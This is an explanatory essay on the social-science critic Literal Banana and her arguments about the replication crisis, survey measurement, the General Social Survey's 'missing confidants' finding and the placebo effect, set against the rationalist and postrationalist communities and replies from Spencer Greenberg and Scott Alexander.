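# Literal Banana, the rationalist community and the postrationalist scene

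## Who Literal Banana is, and who the rationalists and postrationalists are

Literal Banana is the pen name of an essayist who criticises the social sciences, especially psychology, on X (formerly Twitter) and on the blog Carcinisation. She argues that readers should stop taking published studies of human behaviour at face value.

That argument bears on the rationalist community, the people and institutions that grew up around the forum LessWrong and the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher. Rationalists try to reason better than people usually do, often by attaching explicit probabilities to their beliefs. They started partly from psychological research on human error. Postrationalists know that community or used to belong to it, and think its methods leave out important ways of understanding. Literal Banana mostly addresses researchers and readers of studies in general,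 so the implications of her criticism for rationalists usually have to be inferred.

### A banana among humans

Her official biography, published with the Clearer Thinking podcast interview *How meanings get words and social sciences get broken* (2022), describes her as a banana who escaped from a high-tech produce delivery start-up and now lives among humans, trying to understand them through the sciences they use to study themselves. When the host, Spencer Greenberg, asked what makes her a literal banana, she replied that she is literally a banana and that it isn't a joke. She added that she owns a human suit, but that it's not very realistic.

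Literal Banana told Greenberg that, as a banana, she claims no degrees, credentials or expertise, so people should decide whether to take her seriously based on her ideas and how she presents them. She also said that she sometimes writes under a human pseudonym because she wanted people to take her seriously as a person, so she knows the banana persona can make that harder. Readers who want to check her claims have no qualifications to judge her by, so they have to look up the studies she discusses.

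She once trusted social science and was disappointed by it. She told Greenberg that when she first took an interest in humans, she thought "you could just look stuff up" about them in the psychology literature. In The Browser's *A Literal Banana on the problems with social science*, she admitted to her interviewer, Uri Bram, that she had read social science avidly and used it to explain human behaviour to people who hadn't read any. When well-known findings began to collapse, she started going back through things she had accepted. She was embarrassed at how silly some of them looked and wondered what other beliefs she had based on them. She told Bram that it still hurts to come across an old belief she never re-examined.

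Her main essays and interviews are listed below. The 2022 and 2025 interviews have exact dates, but for two of the essays only the latest possible date is certain.

- "Ignorance, a skilled practice", an undated essay on claims about people in general, which skybrian, a user of the forum Tildes, excerpted at length.
- "Survey Chicken", an essay on questionnaires, older than the interview with Bram, which is itself undated.
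- The first interview with Greenberg, 26 May 2022.
- "Against Automaticity", an essay on the idea that hidden influences steer behaviour. It appeared no later than 5 September 2023, when the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2023) released an audio version of a reply to it.
- "A Case Against the Placebo Effect", no later than 20 November 2024, the date of Healthcare Economist's *There is no placebo effect…but we still need them!* (2024), which discusses it.
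- The second interview with Greenberg, Clearer Thinking's *Could the placebo effect be bullshit?* (2025), 16 January 2025.

### The replication crisis

The replication crisis shook her faith. Researchers have discovered, mainly since the early 2010s, that many published findings in psychology and neighbouring fields fail when others repeat the studies.

Part of the explanation is statistical. Psychologists usually call a result significant if data at least that striking would turn up less than one time in twenty when there is no real effect. That threshold assumes a single try. A researcher who measures several outcomes, drops some awkward participants and then tests a few subgroups has had many tries, perhaps without noticing. With ten independent tries, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40 percent. The statistician Andrew Gelman calls this problem the "garden of forking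 paths". Small samples add to the problem because their results vary more. The usual remedies are bigger samples, direct replications, and preregistration, which means recording the plan of analysis before seeing the data.

The most notorious failed findings came from social priming, the theory that slight cues change how people act. In John Bargh's famous experiment, people solved word puzzles containing words like "wrinkle" and "cane", and then supposedly walked out of the laboratory more slowly because the puzzles had made them think of old age. The finding did not hold up. In the 2025 interview, Greenberg said that virtually none of the social priming studies had replicated. Literal Banana had read that no independent laboratory had ever reproduced a priming result, so she checked and found one 2022 paper that had reproduced one of the three effects it tested. She reported it, though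 she still didn't think the effect was real.

Researchers also had trouble reproducing ego depletion, the theory that hard decisions use up a limited stock of self-control. In 2022 she described two recent attempts. One found no effect in its main analysis, and the other found an effect size of 0.1, below what psychologists conventionally call small. One team that reported no effect included a researcher from the original work.

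The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Here's Why Automaticity Is Real Actually*, his Astral Codex Ten reply to "Against Automaticity", that the core research on cognitive biases (systematic errors in judgment) has survived the replication crisis. One of his examples is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Research habits have changed too. The psychologist Daniel Lakens said on another episode of Clearer Thinking that things are sometimes pretty good nowadays, although he still sees some old practices. The crisis alone is therefore a reason to distrust some literatures a great deal and others less. Literal Banana goes further because she thinks that failed replications are a symptom of a deeper problem, and that even large, carefully preregistered studies can use methods that provide almost no information about the grand concepts in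 their titles.

### The rationalist community

Rationalists have a stake in this because their movement began with cognitive bias. The New Atlantis' *Rational Magic*, a long piece of reporting on the scene, starts the story with Overcoming Bias, a blog founded in 2006 on which Yudkowsky wrote alongside the economist Robin Hanson. It was about the ways people fool themselves and how they might train themselves to do better. Yudkowsky's chief worry was that a hostile artificial intelligence would wipe out humanity, and he wanted recruits. (He found many of them through a Harry Potter fan fiction of nearly 700,000 words.)

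In 2009 he launched LessWrong. His essays from those years, which readers call the Sequences, cover topics from quantum physics to how to change one's mind, and became the community's founding texts. Other contributors soon started their own blogs. Alexander started Slate Star Codex in 2013 and now writes Astral Codex Ten. The movement also developed an offline community, much of it around Berkeley, with group houses, parties and, from 2012, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran training seminars. Effective altruism, a related movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort, grew up alongside it.

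Sheon Han's essay *Rat Traps* cites a 2024 survey of Alexander's readers in which 35 percent chose the label "liberal", 30 percent "social democratic" and only about 20 percent "libertarian". Outsiders nonetheless often take the whole group for libertarians.

What rationalists share is more a way of holding opinions than a set of them. Belief comes in degrees, on their view, and a careful thinker says what the degree is. Someone is well calibrated if the claims she holds with 70 percent confidence turn out to be true about seven times in ten. New evidence should then move the number by the amount that Bayes' rule prescribes. In terms of odds, the rule is:

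new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose a reader thinks a surprising claim about human behaviour has a 25 percent chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 3, and then sees a study with a significant result in its favour. If such studies get significant results 80 percent of the time when the effect is real and 5 percent of the time when it isn't, the result is 16 times as likely if the effect is real. The odds become 16 to 3, and the reader should now be about 84 percent confident. But if loose analysis raises the 5 percent to 40 percent, the result is only twice as likely if the effect is real, and the same study should leave the reader 40 percent confident.

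The arithmetic is right both times, but Bayes' rule doesn't determine whether to put in 5 percent or 40. The replication crisis was in effect evidence that this number was worse than people had assumed. Someone can be careful about updating (the rationalists' word for revising a belief on new evidence) and still end up badly wrong by trusting the literature too much.

Alexander partly concedes that rationalists trusted research on cognitive biases too much. When the biases were new, he writes, people toyed with the thought that knowing about them would let you outsmart everyone else. Some rationalists "definitely did", and so did behavioural scientists. He admits this early over-enthusiasm about what the findings were good for, but defends the findings themselves.

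### The postrationalists and tpot

The postrationalists' complaints began instead with how rationalists were living. Gordon, the speaker in *A Short History of Postrationality*, traces his part of the movement to a house party in Berkeley in 2014 or 2015, where he and two friends, Malcolm Ocean and Ethan Ashkii, talked about the psychologist Robert Kegan. A reading group followed. Its members were frustrated that many of their friends had gone through CFAR's training and still weren't achieving their goals. To find what was missing, the group read a tennis manual heavily influenced by Zen, a book on improvised theatre, Kegan's work on adult development, and *Meaningness*, an online book by David Chapman.

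Gordon thinks he got this circle to call itself postrationalist. He had been reading about how postmodern philosophy grew out of modernism, and wanted a word for something that builds on rationality without discarding it. He regretted the choice almost at once, because people who had never learned the rationalists' tools and simply disliked thinking hard could use it as an excuse. This account comes only from Gordon's memory. He is unsure of the year and invites corrections from others who were there. Someone outside his circle may well have used the word independently.

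His main charge is that a typical rationalist is "secretly a logical positivist", someone who thinks that enough careful reasoning could in principle yield a complete and accurate description of the world. Most rationalists would deny this. Gordon replies that they still act as if it were true, which he admits amounts to psychoanalysing his opponents. The accusation is hard to refute because it is hard to test.

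The people The New Atlantis interviewed had more personal reasons. Tyler Alterman, a former director of growth at the Centre for Effective Altruism, compared his time there to a vitamin deficiency. He had put aside friendship and "useless" kinds of creativity, believing that clear thinking and doing good required it, and it took a long spell of depression and illness to convince him that he couldn't function without them. He also came to think that rationalists were neglecting intuition as a way of finding things out. Others took up meditation, ritual or Tarot. These people share a sense that a life organised around measurable goals had crowded out beauty, meaning and ordinary affection.

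By then the conversation had moved online. Gordon's circle drifted apart in person but linked up with readers of Ribbonfarm, Venkatesh Rao's blog, many of whom had reached similar ideas without passing through LessWrong, and the combined scene settled on Twitter. By about 2023, when The New Atlantis described it, members jokingly called it "this part of Twitter", or tpot. The magazine treats tpot and the postrationalists as one subculture, but tpot is probably better described as a loose network of accounts that overlaps with them, since people can take part without any history with LessWrong or opinion of it. Pseudonyms are common there, so Literal Banana's persona, a banana with views on psychology, stands out less than it would elsewhere.

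Hardly any of this is about bad studies. Alterman could have felt just as starved if every psychology experiment had replicated, and whether rationalists are happy has no bearing on Literal Banana's case against questionnaires.

### "We have noticed the skulls"

Rationalists have a stock reply to outside critics, which Alexander gave in Slate Star Codex's *Yes, We Have Noticed The Skulls*. He first parodies a critic who has never read any economics and complains that economists think everybody is perfectly rational. Economists know these complaints and, in his view, invented most of the good ones. He then parodies a critic of rationalists, who says that they ignore expertise, behave like a religion, want to be Spock, and think they can work out everything from an armchair.

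Alexander replies that rationalists have worried about these problems from the start, and that they know earlier movements to remake thought or society on rational lines failed. They keep public lists of their past mistakes. They also invoke "Chesterton's fence", the rule that you shouldn't remove something until you know why it was put there. He argues that they can hardly despise academia, since about 20 percent of those over thirty in a recent community survey had doctorates. He grants that the early days on Overcoming Bias and LessWrong had a lot of what the critics describe. He expects that rationalists are still making horrendous mistakes, but thinks they are new ones.

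The first commenter, Ashley Yakeley, told Alexander that he had attacked a straw man. Alexander replied that rationalists really do get the kind of criticism he was answering. Yakeley pointed to a better critic, the writer Will Wilkinson, whose objection (as Yakeley understood it) was that getting the right answer to everything is usually the wrong goal. Some readers thought Alexander should have "steelmanned" his opponents, meaning put their claims in the strongest form before judging them. Another commenter, nelshoy, distinguished what rationalists do from what they have discussed and are aware of. I think the essay is weakest on this distinction, because a community can discuss a fault for ten years and still commit it.

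Alexander's essay defends rationalists against the charge that they look down on academic research. It doesn't address Literal Banana's view that readers of all kinds believe such research far too easily, and a high share of doctorates doesn't answer that criticism either. When "Against Automaticity" came out, Alexander answered it study by study rather than telling her that the community had heard it all before.

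## Why she distrusts studies, and how her critics answer

Literal Banana mainly objects to how a great many studies of human behaviour treat abstractions, by which she means general nouns such as "trust", "happiness" or "generosity". Researchers who begin with a question about generosity, for example, can't observe generosity itself, so they pick something they can count, usually answers to a questionnaire or choices in a laboratory game. Then they report what they counted as a discovery about generosity.

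Suppose some players each receive a little money and decide how much to put into a shared pot. A researcher treats the contributions as a measure of trust and finds that one group puts in more than another. At this point, the finding is only about contributions. On Clearer Thinking in 2022, Literal Banana said that authors often slip from this narrow laboratory meaning of "trust" to the ordinary one within a single paper. She doesn't object to the ordinary word. People in conversation can stop and sort out what they mean by it, but a reader of the paper can't.

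One of her examples is whether attractive people are more generous. Researchers who use economic games get one answer and those who use surveys get the opposite. She thinks neither is right, because the question is too general to have an answer. The example doesn't show this. If two measures of generosity disagree, at least one is poor, but somebody might still find a good one.

Larger samples and preregistration don't fix this step, because neither makes contributions to the pot a better measure of trust. Literal Banana told The Browser that she still sees very large, perfectly preregistered studies with "something extremely wrong" in them. She says the best plain statement of the problem is "The Generalizability Crisis" by the psychologist Tal Yarkoni, who argues that researchers draw conclusions about whole ranges of tasks, wordings and settings after sampling hardly any of them.

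### Claims about people in general

In "Ignorance, a skilled practice" she makes a related point using the linguistic term "indexical", which describes an expression whose meaning depends on who is speaking, when and where. "This guy arrived just now", an example from the passages skybrian excerpted, tells you almost nothing unless you were there. Health and science headlines such as "Can a healthy diet reduce your risk of hearing loss?" are at the other extreme, because they are about people in general, at no particular time or place. She calls such knowledge non-indexical and complains that people assume it "always exists and is easy to get".

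She traces one such claim, a number about domestic violence that she calls The Fact, back to its origins. A hotline, CNN and the Guardian have all repeated it as true. In sources from the late 1970s she found "three to five" and "four or five". Today the usual figure is seven, with variants as high as "seven to nine". She thinks the early figures probably came from an oral tradition, and that people are probably still passing the number on by word of mouth.

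She accepts some vagueness but objects to vague talk that has acquired the authority of measurement. Near the start of "Ignorance, a skilled practice", she writes that most bullshit is good and that nobody could learn anything without it. She calls survey instruments "word laundering", presumably because they turn loose words into clean numbers.

### What people mean when they tick a box

In her summary of "Survey Chicken" for The Browser, she says that surveys at best measure how the people surveyed use language. For example, psychologists often measure conscientiousness, one of the "Big Five" personality traits, by asking people things like whether they are hard workers. The answer depends on whom they compare themselves with. Someone with very industrious colleagues may say no and someone with idle friends may say yes, even though the first works longer hours. Asking a friend to fill in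 the form instead only changes whose interpretation the researcher relies on.

She also suspects that some impressive correlations come from asking nearly the same thing twice. In one study, conscientiousness strongly predicted grades, but the researchers had written their own questions, which were largely about how well students managed to study. By contrast, she described a preprint with about 3,000 participants in which the correlation between conscientiousness and educational attainment was 0.04, or 0.06 after some adjustments. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation it accounts for, which here is less than half of one percent, too little for anyone to notice in daily life.

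Spencer Greenberg, the podcast's host, designs surveys himself and gave an example from his own work. He was trying to measure the sunk cost fallacy, which is carrying on with something because of what you have already spent on it. His team asked people to imagine that they were full and disliked their restaurant meal, and asked whether they would go on eating. Most said yes, which looked like the fallacy, but when the team asked why, many explained that it would be rude to stop in front of a companion. When the team specified that the diner was alone, people worried about the chef's feelings. A less careful researcher would have published the first version, but it took Greenberg's team four or five to get rid of these problems.

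Literal Banana's favourite surveys are the ones somebody has checked in this way. The Conflict Tactics Scale is a questionnaire about domestic abuse that lists specific acts, since victims may not think of what happened to them as abuse. A kick or a bite counts as severe. When researchers interviewed people about their answers, they found that the kick had often happened during play-wrestling in bed. She thinks the scale "massively exaggerates" the level of abuse, but she gave no estimate of how much, so the example supports distrust of the total more than it supports any particular lower figure.

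### The missing confidants

Her most instructive case is a famous study of loneliness. *Social Isolation in America* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Brashears, 2006) compared two rounds of the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Interviewers asked people face to face who they had discussed "matters important to you" with over the previous six months, and wrote down first names or initials. If someone gave fewer than five names, the interviewer asked whether there was anyone else.

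The average number of confidants people named fell from 2.94 in 1985 (1,531 people) to 2.08 in 2004 (1,467 people). The share who named nobody rose from 10.0 to 24.6 percent, and the most common answer went from three to zero. Literal Banana says that more than 3,000 papers have cited the study and that researchers still cite it.

By the usual standards this was good work. The samples were national, the wording was identical, and the main analysis copied one that the sociologist Peter Marsden had published in 1987, which left little room to pick an analysis for the result it gave. The paper also warned that the data might overestimate the number of isolated people, and that readers shouldn't take the answers too literally, since other researchers had found that some people counted a haircut as an "important matter".

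The trouble came from some of the interviewers. Anthony Paik and Kenneth Sanchagrin examined the answers interviewer by interviewer, and they report significant interviewer effects in the 2004 and 2010 surveys and in other national samples (abstract reprinted in Lewis 2013, *Buddy system*). They call the rise in isolation "an artifact" in their title. Marsden, Fekete and Baum (2019), in *Contributions of the General Social Survey to Egocentric Network Research*, explain that the people with no confidants in 2004 were clustered in the caseloads of particular interviewers.

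One plausible reason an interviewer would come back with so many blanks is that each name led to more questions. For up to five confidants, the interviewer had to ask about each person's sex, race, age, education and connection to the respondent. The interviewer also had to ask how close each pair of confidants was to each other, which meant ten pairs for five names. With no names, both parties could skip these questions. Literal Banana offered a similar explanation, that people wanted to get off the phone, although these interviews took place in person. She also made an easy slip of the kind she warns about, describing the task as naming your friends, which isn't quite what the interviewers asked.

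A made-up example shows why a larger sample would not have helped. Suppose that 10 percent of people really have no confidants, and that most interviewers record this correctly. The rest, who do a fifth of the interviews, record no names 85 percent of the time. The survey will then report that 25 percent of people have no confidants (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 85). With about 1,500 simple random interviews, the margin of error is roughly two percentage points. With 15,000 it falls to about 0.7, but the result is still 25 percent, so the extra interviews would only make people more confident in the wrong number.

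Careless interviewers may be only part of the explanation. In a 2010 experiment, Marsden varied where the confidant questions came in the interview. The table compares his results with the original ones.

| Interviews | Average number of confidants | Share naming nobody |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 2.94 | 10.0% |
| 2004 | 2.08 | 24.6% |
| 2010, questions midway through, as in 1985 | 2.5 | about 5% |
| 2010, questions near the end, as in 2004 | 2.1 | over 20% |

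So moving the same questions towards the end of a long interview was enough to produce what looked like an epidemic of isolation. Researchers also found 41 miscoded cases, but these made up under 3 percent of the 2004 sample, too few to explain the jump. *Important Matters in Political Context* (2017) offers another explanation, that the 2004 survey took place during a highly polarised election period. The gap in network size between partisan and nonpartisan voters was larger that year than in any other round.

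Other questions in the same survey produced very different counts of Americans' friends. When interviewers asked in 1998 how many good friends people had, the median answer was four. In 2002 they asked separately about close friends at work, in the neighbourhood and elsewhere, and the median total was eight. It isn't obvious which of these numbers best measures how many close friends Americans have.

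This is about as good an example as Literal Banana could hope for, but it doesn't support everything she says about surveys. Sociologists used surveys to find the fault. Marsden ran an experiment on the questionnaire, and the sociologist Claude Fischer compared the result with other data, including other questions from the same survey. Fischer concluded that Americans' ties to family and friends had changed little. If questionnaires measured only how people use words, it's hard to see how anyone could have corrected the error. The correction also doesn't rule out a smaller decline, since the average in Marsden's 1985-style interviews was still only 2.5.

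### "Instant steelmanning"

Readers could have wondered about the interviewers in 2006. Literal Banana thinks people often have such doubts and then suppress them. She told The Browser about someone who replied to the debunking of a bad study. The person had been suspicious at first, but "just assumed they measured it in an appropriate way". She called this going "from doubt to instant steelmanning". Here the reader strengthens the study by imagining a sound method the researchers never used.

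Steelmanning is a good habit in an argument, because an opponent may have expressed a decent idea badly. It's less obviously good for judging a study, because a reader can improve the author's reasoning but not the questionnaire. She told Greenberg that her own starting assumption about a paper is "this is probably fake". At the time of the interview, she was compiling a list of abstractions and the methods used to measure them, hoping that people who saw enough of these pairings would stop giving researchers the benefit of the doubt.

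She does worry about where this leads. She told The Browser that bad beliefs and "trash institutions" may be supporting something, and that what replaces them could be worse. But she cares more about truth than about "hypothetical utilitarian calculations about possible futures". She was describing her own doubts and didn't mention effective altruists, who make calculations of that kind. She doesn't think the findings that failed to replicate were supporting much, and told Greenberg that little changed in the world when they collapsed. He pointed out that people had stopped power posing (standing in an expansive posture to feel confident), which he thinks probably works.

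### Greenberg's replies

Greenberg agreed with a good deal of this in 2022. He skips from a paper's abstract to its methods and results, because he finds the authors' interpretation often makes things more confusing. But he didn't think her objections to surveys were devastating. Someone might rate their pain several times a day, going from four to five and then down to two or three after taking a drug. Nobody knows whether this person's five matches anyone else's, but that doesn't matter because their ratings are compared only with each other.

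Literal Banana conceded that this is "not nothing" and that surveys can be meaningful. She still worried that a treatment can change how people report pain without changing the pain. This worry became the centre of her argument about placebos.

Greenberg's more general reply was Bayesian. To learn about the world, he said, you need an experiment whose result is much more likely if your hypothesis is true than if it is false. He thinks such experiments are often quite easy to design, even with slight changes to existing methods. He argued that people predict one another's behaviour well enough to get through the day, so there must be regularities for researchers to find.

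The principle is right, and Literal Banana's objection can be written in the same terms. Let *m* be the chance that a measure really tracks the abstraction. Imagine a flawless study with unlimited participants. If the measure works, the result is positive whenever the claim is true and never when it is false. If the measure doesn't work, something else decides the result, and a positive one is as likely as not either way. The chance of a positive result is then (1 + *m*) ÷ 2 if the claim is true and (1 − *m*) ÷ 2 if it is false. Dividing one by the other gives

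strength of the evidence = (1 + *m*) ÷ (1 − *m*)

When *m* is 90 percent, the result is 19 times as likely if the claim is true, and a reader who starts out 25 percent confident should end up about 86 percent confident. When *m* is 50 percent, the ratio is 3 and the same reader should end up at 50 percent. When *m* is 20 percent, the ratio is 1.5 and the reader should end up at 33 percent. The ratios are lower if the "something else" almost always produces a positive result, as it might when two questionnaires contain much the same questions. Adding participants doesn't help, because the formula already assumes an unlimited number.

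So Greenberg can be right that a flawed study provides evidence while Literal Banana is right that it provides very little. They disagree about how often *m* is high, and neither had a count. She replied that she doesn't want people to think good experiments are impossible, only that good information from one is "really hard and rare". He said he quite often changes his mind after reading what researchers did and found. She said this is very rare for her, though it happens more than "0% of the time".

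They came closest to agreement on practical questions. Greenberg's website has a tool that takes people through a major decision. He can test it without a general theory of good decisions, by asking whether its users are happier with their choices than they would have been without it. Test participants and later users get exactly the same program, so it is safer to generalise from one group to the other. Literal Banana called this "awesome", and later said that his approach sounded like "a good start", because it was meant for specific people and a specific outcome. She would still check for tricks, because users' happiness with their choices will presumably be measured by a survey, so part of the problem remains.

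### How far this concerns rationalists

Literal Banana didn't mention rationalists, LessWrong, effective altruism or forecasting in either of these conversations. Applying her argument to them is an inference, though a fairly natural one, since anyone who updates on published studies has to assign some value to *m*. Greenberg uses Bayes' rule as rationalists do, and he recommended a Slate Star Codex article to her when they disagreed about antidepressants, but he was speaking as someone who runs studies and builds tools from them, not as a representative of the community.

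Scott Alexander is much closer to the centre of the rationalist community, and some of his scepticism predates his exchange with Literal Banana. Slate Star Codex's *Devoodooifying Psychology* (2016) compares social priming to the idea that people named Dennis are drawn to dentistry, which many believed for years until someone reanalysed the statistics and found it false. By the time she published "Against Automaticity", he had already given up on some of the ideas she attacked in it.

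But she was also attacking things Alexander believed. Her list of what isn't real includes nudges and "most 'cognitive biases'". She admitted that she was making "an extreme case" and invited someone to write the opposite one. In his reply on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander points out that a large replication confirmed the main findings of prospect theory, the account of how people weigh gains and losses that won Daniel Kahneman a Nobel Prize. He also gives readers a list of scrambled religious words, in which most people turn "OGD" into "god" and never think of "dog". He says this is priming too, and that the mistake was to suppose such an effect could make people walk like the elderly.

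His best evidence comes from New York taxis, where card machines suggested one set of tips for shorter rides and another for longer ones. Economists used data on 13 million rides to compare passengers on either side of the cut-off, who should have been much alike apart from the buttons they saw. The suggested amounts significantly changed what people tipped. The economists then found the same effect in another set of millions of rides.

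Literal Banana's argument about abstractions hardly applies here. The researchers wanted to know about tips, and they measured tips, in dollars, from people who were spending their own money and didn't know they were being studied. Her argument would apply again if someone cited the taxi results as proof that people are automatons. Alexander accepts a mild version of that conclusion. He writes that people do most things without deliberating, but that they are "pretty robust" to changes in their surroundings and think harder when they notice signs that someone is trying to fool them. He compares cognitive biases to optical illusions, which are real and can be striking in a demonstration but seldom cause much trouble in ordinary life.

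## The placebo effect as a test of the disagreement

Literal Banana and Greenberg had argued in general terms about how much anyone can learn from a flawed measurement. With the placebo effect, they had a specific case and hundreds of randomised trials to argue over. In "A Case Against the Placebo Effect", Literal Banana argues that inert treatments such as sugar pills don't heal anybody, through belief or otherwise. She still wants researchers to use them. In the summary that Healthcare Economist reprinted, she writes that the placebo's true power is "as a blind", because a dummy pill keeps patients and doctors from knowing who got the real drug.

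Before the January 2025 conversation on Clearer Thinking, Greenberg polled Twitter users on how much relief a chronic pain patient would get over the next month if a doctor convinced them that a sugar pill would work. Only 6 percent of respondents expected no relief. The most popular answer, with 41 percent, was slight relief.

### Why people get better on placebos

In antidepressant trials, people who take the placebo usually improve a great deal, and those who take the drug improve only a little more. The placebo group's improvement includes the effects of everything else that happened during the trial, so it can't all be credited to the placebo. For example, episodes of depression can end on their own, as colds do. Literal Banana adds that staff may exaggerate symptoms at the start so that more patients qualify.

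Regression to the mean makes this worse. People tend to enter trials when they feel unusually bad, and by the next measurement they have usually moved back towards normal. Suppose a group's pain varies from week to week around 50 on a 100-point scale, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and a trial admits only people who score 60 or more on the day. They will average about 65 on admission and about 50 a few weeks later, an improvement of 15 points without any treatment.

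Henry Beecher's 1955 paper "The Powerful Placebo", which did a lot to spread the belief, measured this kind of before-and-after change. Even so, his results were modest, according to the 2021 article *Placebos in clinical care*. In one trial he cited, all nine soldiers who received methadone reported satisfactory pain relief, but only two of the nine who received a placebo did.

Trials can correct for this by adding a group that gets neither the drug nor the placebo. Natural recovery and regression to the mean affect this group too, so they can't explain why a placebo group does better than the untreated group.

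### What trials with an untreated group found

Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche (2010), in *Placebo interventions for all clinical conditions*, collected trials of this kind for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. They had usable results from 202 trials covering 60 conditions, from pain to compulsive nail biting. Because the trials used different scales, the reviewers converted the results to standardised effect sizes (also called Cohen's d):

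effect size = (untreated group's average − placebo group's average) ÷ standard deviation

Higher scores mean worse symptoms here, so a positive effect size favours the placebo. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient relapsed, the measure is the relative risk, which is the rate of bad outcomes with a placebo divided by the rate without one.

| Type of outcome | Trials | Result | 95% confidence interval |
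|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's report, on a scale | 109 | effect size 0.26 | 0.19 to 0.32 |
| Observer's report, on a scale | 49 | effect size 0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Yes or no | 44 | relative risk 0.93 | 0.88 to 0.99 |

Greenberg quoted the same three results on the podcast. The relative risk means that if 50 out of 100 untreated patients had a bad outcome, 46 or 47 out of 100 patients given a placebo would have one.

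On a 100-point pain scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, an effect size of 0.26 is a difference of 6.5 points. The 25 is a fair assumption, since the standard deviation averaged 24 in the 16 pain trials that used such a scale. Literal Banana treats about 10 points as the smallest difference a patient would notice. Greenberg pointed out that some drugs people find obviously effective, such as sleeping pills, also look weak when their effects are measured in standard deviations. Literal Banana replied that this is a reason to prefer plain units, such as minutes taken to fall asleep.

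However, the effects varied widely across the trials behind this average. Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche call it "questionable" to pool all the trials that used scales, because small trials found bigger effects and results differed even among large ones. They judged only 16 of the 202 trials to be at low risk of bias. Among the well-run pain trials, four German studies of sham acupuncture found an average effect of 0.68, or 16 points out of 100, while three others found 0.13, or 3 points.

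Literal Banana told Greenberg that the most recent analysis found a three-point effect on pain and that another had found six. If she meant this review, the three-point figure excludes the acupuncture trials. She didn't mention the sixteen-point effect, which is well above her own threshold and about three quarters of the effect of anti-inflammatory drugs on arthritis pain.

Greenberg did his own check, in which he excluded every trial with fewer than 100 people per group. That left nine trials with outcomes on a scale and nine with yes-or-no outcomes. Only one of the scale trials and two of the yes-or-no trials were statistically significant, and the average differences were very small. He called the analysis "pretty brutal on the placebo effect", though he thought it was compatible with a small effect, or with one that appears only in certain conditions.

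A trial with 100 people per group will often miss a small effect. If the true effect were 0.26, such a trial would detect it about 45 percent of the time, so around four of the nine should have been significant. If it were 0.13, the chance would be about 15 percent, and one or two significant results would be typical. Greenberg's result of one in nine therefore suggests that the usual effect is smaller than the published average, but doesn't show that it is zero.

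His cut-off also excluded some of the best evidence for the other side. The four German acupuncture trials had a total of 544 people in their placebo and untreated groups, so at least two of them, and probably all four, were too small to meet it.

### Politeness, role-playing and automaticity

Untreated patients in a trial know they are getting nothing, and Literal Banana thinks this accounts for what is left of the placebo effect. In her view, patients who are given a pill understand that they are supposed to get better, so they report at least a little improvement out of politeness. This is response bias, her old worry that reports of pain can change when the pain doesn't. She thinks it also affects trials in which researchers openly tell people that the pill is a placebo. She read in an analysis of such trials that participants were excited to take part and described the project as crazy,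 and people that keen may want to tell the researchers that it worked.

Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche also worried about "polite patients", and their results fit the idea quite well. The effect was 0.26 both for patients' own reports and for observers' measurements that needed the patient's cooperation, but it was 0.12 and not statistically significant for observers' measurements that didn't. On laboratory tests, the placebo groups did slightly worse than the untreated ones, which Literal Banana attributes to noise.

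A 2007 reanalysis, *Evidence for placebo effects on physical but not on biochemical outcome parameters*, fits her view less well. It covered 26 trials from the reviewers' earlier collection and found an effect of 0.22 on physical measures, although biochemical measures again moved slightly in the wrong direction. Some physical measures depend on effort, such as how hard a patient blows into a tube, so cooperation may explain part of the effect. The result still counts against the claim that placebos never change anything objective.

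Another bias works in the opposite direction. In 13 acupuncture trials, untreated patients reported taking more painkillers than those who got the sham treatment, which would make the sham look less effective than it was. Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche think the two biases probably partly cancel out, so Greenberg was too quick to say that the small average is, if anything, an overestimate.

The larger difficulty is that real pain relief would produce the same pattern as politeness. Patients would report less pain, and their blood tests would stay the same. The gap between reports and laboratory results is therefore good evidence that placebos don't heal the body, but almost no evidence about whether people feel better.

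Her suspicion of placebos came partly from her case against "automaticity", the belief that small cues can control people. After social priming collapsed, she looked for what the failed findings had in common, and automaticity was one answer. The placebo effect seemed similar to her, since it was also a large, predictable psychological effect that supposedly works on nearly everyone. She told Greenberg that the placebo effect might be "about as real as the priming science".

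The comparison with priming is a good reason to check the placebo literature, but it isn't evidence about what is in it. The comparison is also imperfect, because people in a priming experiment aren't supposed to notice the cue, whereas a doctor who hands over a pill and says it will help is being explicit. In Literal Banana's own account, patients understand this message and work out how to respond, which is nearly the opposite of responding automatically.

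### Effects larger than morphine's

Most trials in the Cochrane review were designed to test some other treatment. Researchers who study the placebo effect itself, often by burning or chilling volunteers' arms, report far larger effects. Literal Banana cites meta-analyses with average effect sizes well above 1 and as high as 1.73, and some individual studies above 7. She notes that many of these effects are larger than those of fentanyl or morphine.

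An effect of 7 is suspicious on arithmetic alone. With the spread typical of the pain trials, about 2.4 points on a ten-point scale, it would mean a difference of nearly 17 points. An effect that large is possible only if the people within each group give almost identical ratings. She told Greenberg that when she looks into enormous effects, she sometimes finds an implausibly small standard deviation. It's hard to believe that the volunteers' ratings vary that little, even if they may well vary less than patients' ratings because every volunteer receives the same burn.

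Greenberg suggested that these researchers might have chosen situations in which placebos work. Literal Banana granted that they could be better at evoking the effect, but she thinks biased research is more likely. More than half the studies in one of the first meta-analyses came from a single laboratory, which reported massive effects. In her experience, placebo studies that carefully report how the researchers assigned and blinded their subjects tend to find small, non-significant effects. She doesn't assume fraud. A laboratory that recruits its own students and staff may get people who already believe in placebos and know how a good subject behaves.

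The Cochrane review can't settle this, because Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche excluded experiments that inflicted pain on healthy volunteers. Among the trials they included, the 28 designed to study placebos found an average effect of 0.34, compared with 0.20 for the rest. Either explanation predicts a difference in that direction, but 0.34 is far below 1.73.

She also objects to how some of these experiments work. Researchers tell volunteers that every electric shock will be equally strong, then secretly give weaker ones whenever a green light is on. Later they make the shocks equal. At first the volunteers still rate the green-light shocks as milder, but they soon notice that the light no longer signals a weaker shock. Literal Banana calls this gaslighting. She thinks it shows that people can be briefly tricked into guessing wrong, which isn't what most people mean by a placebo effect.

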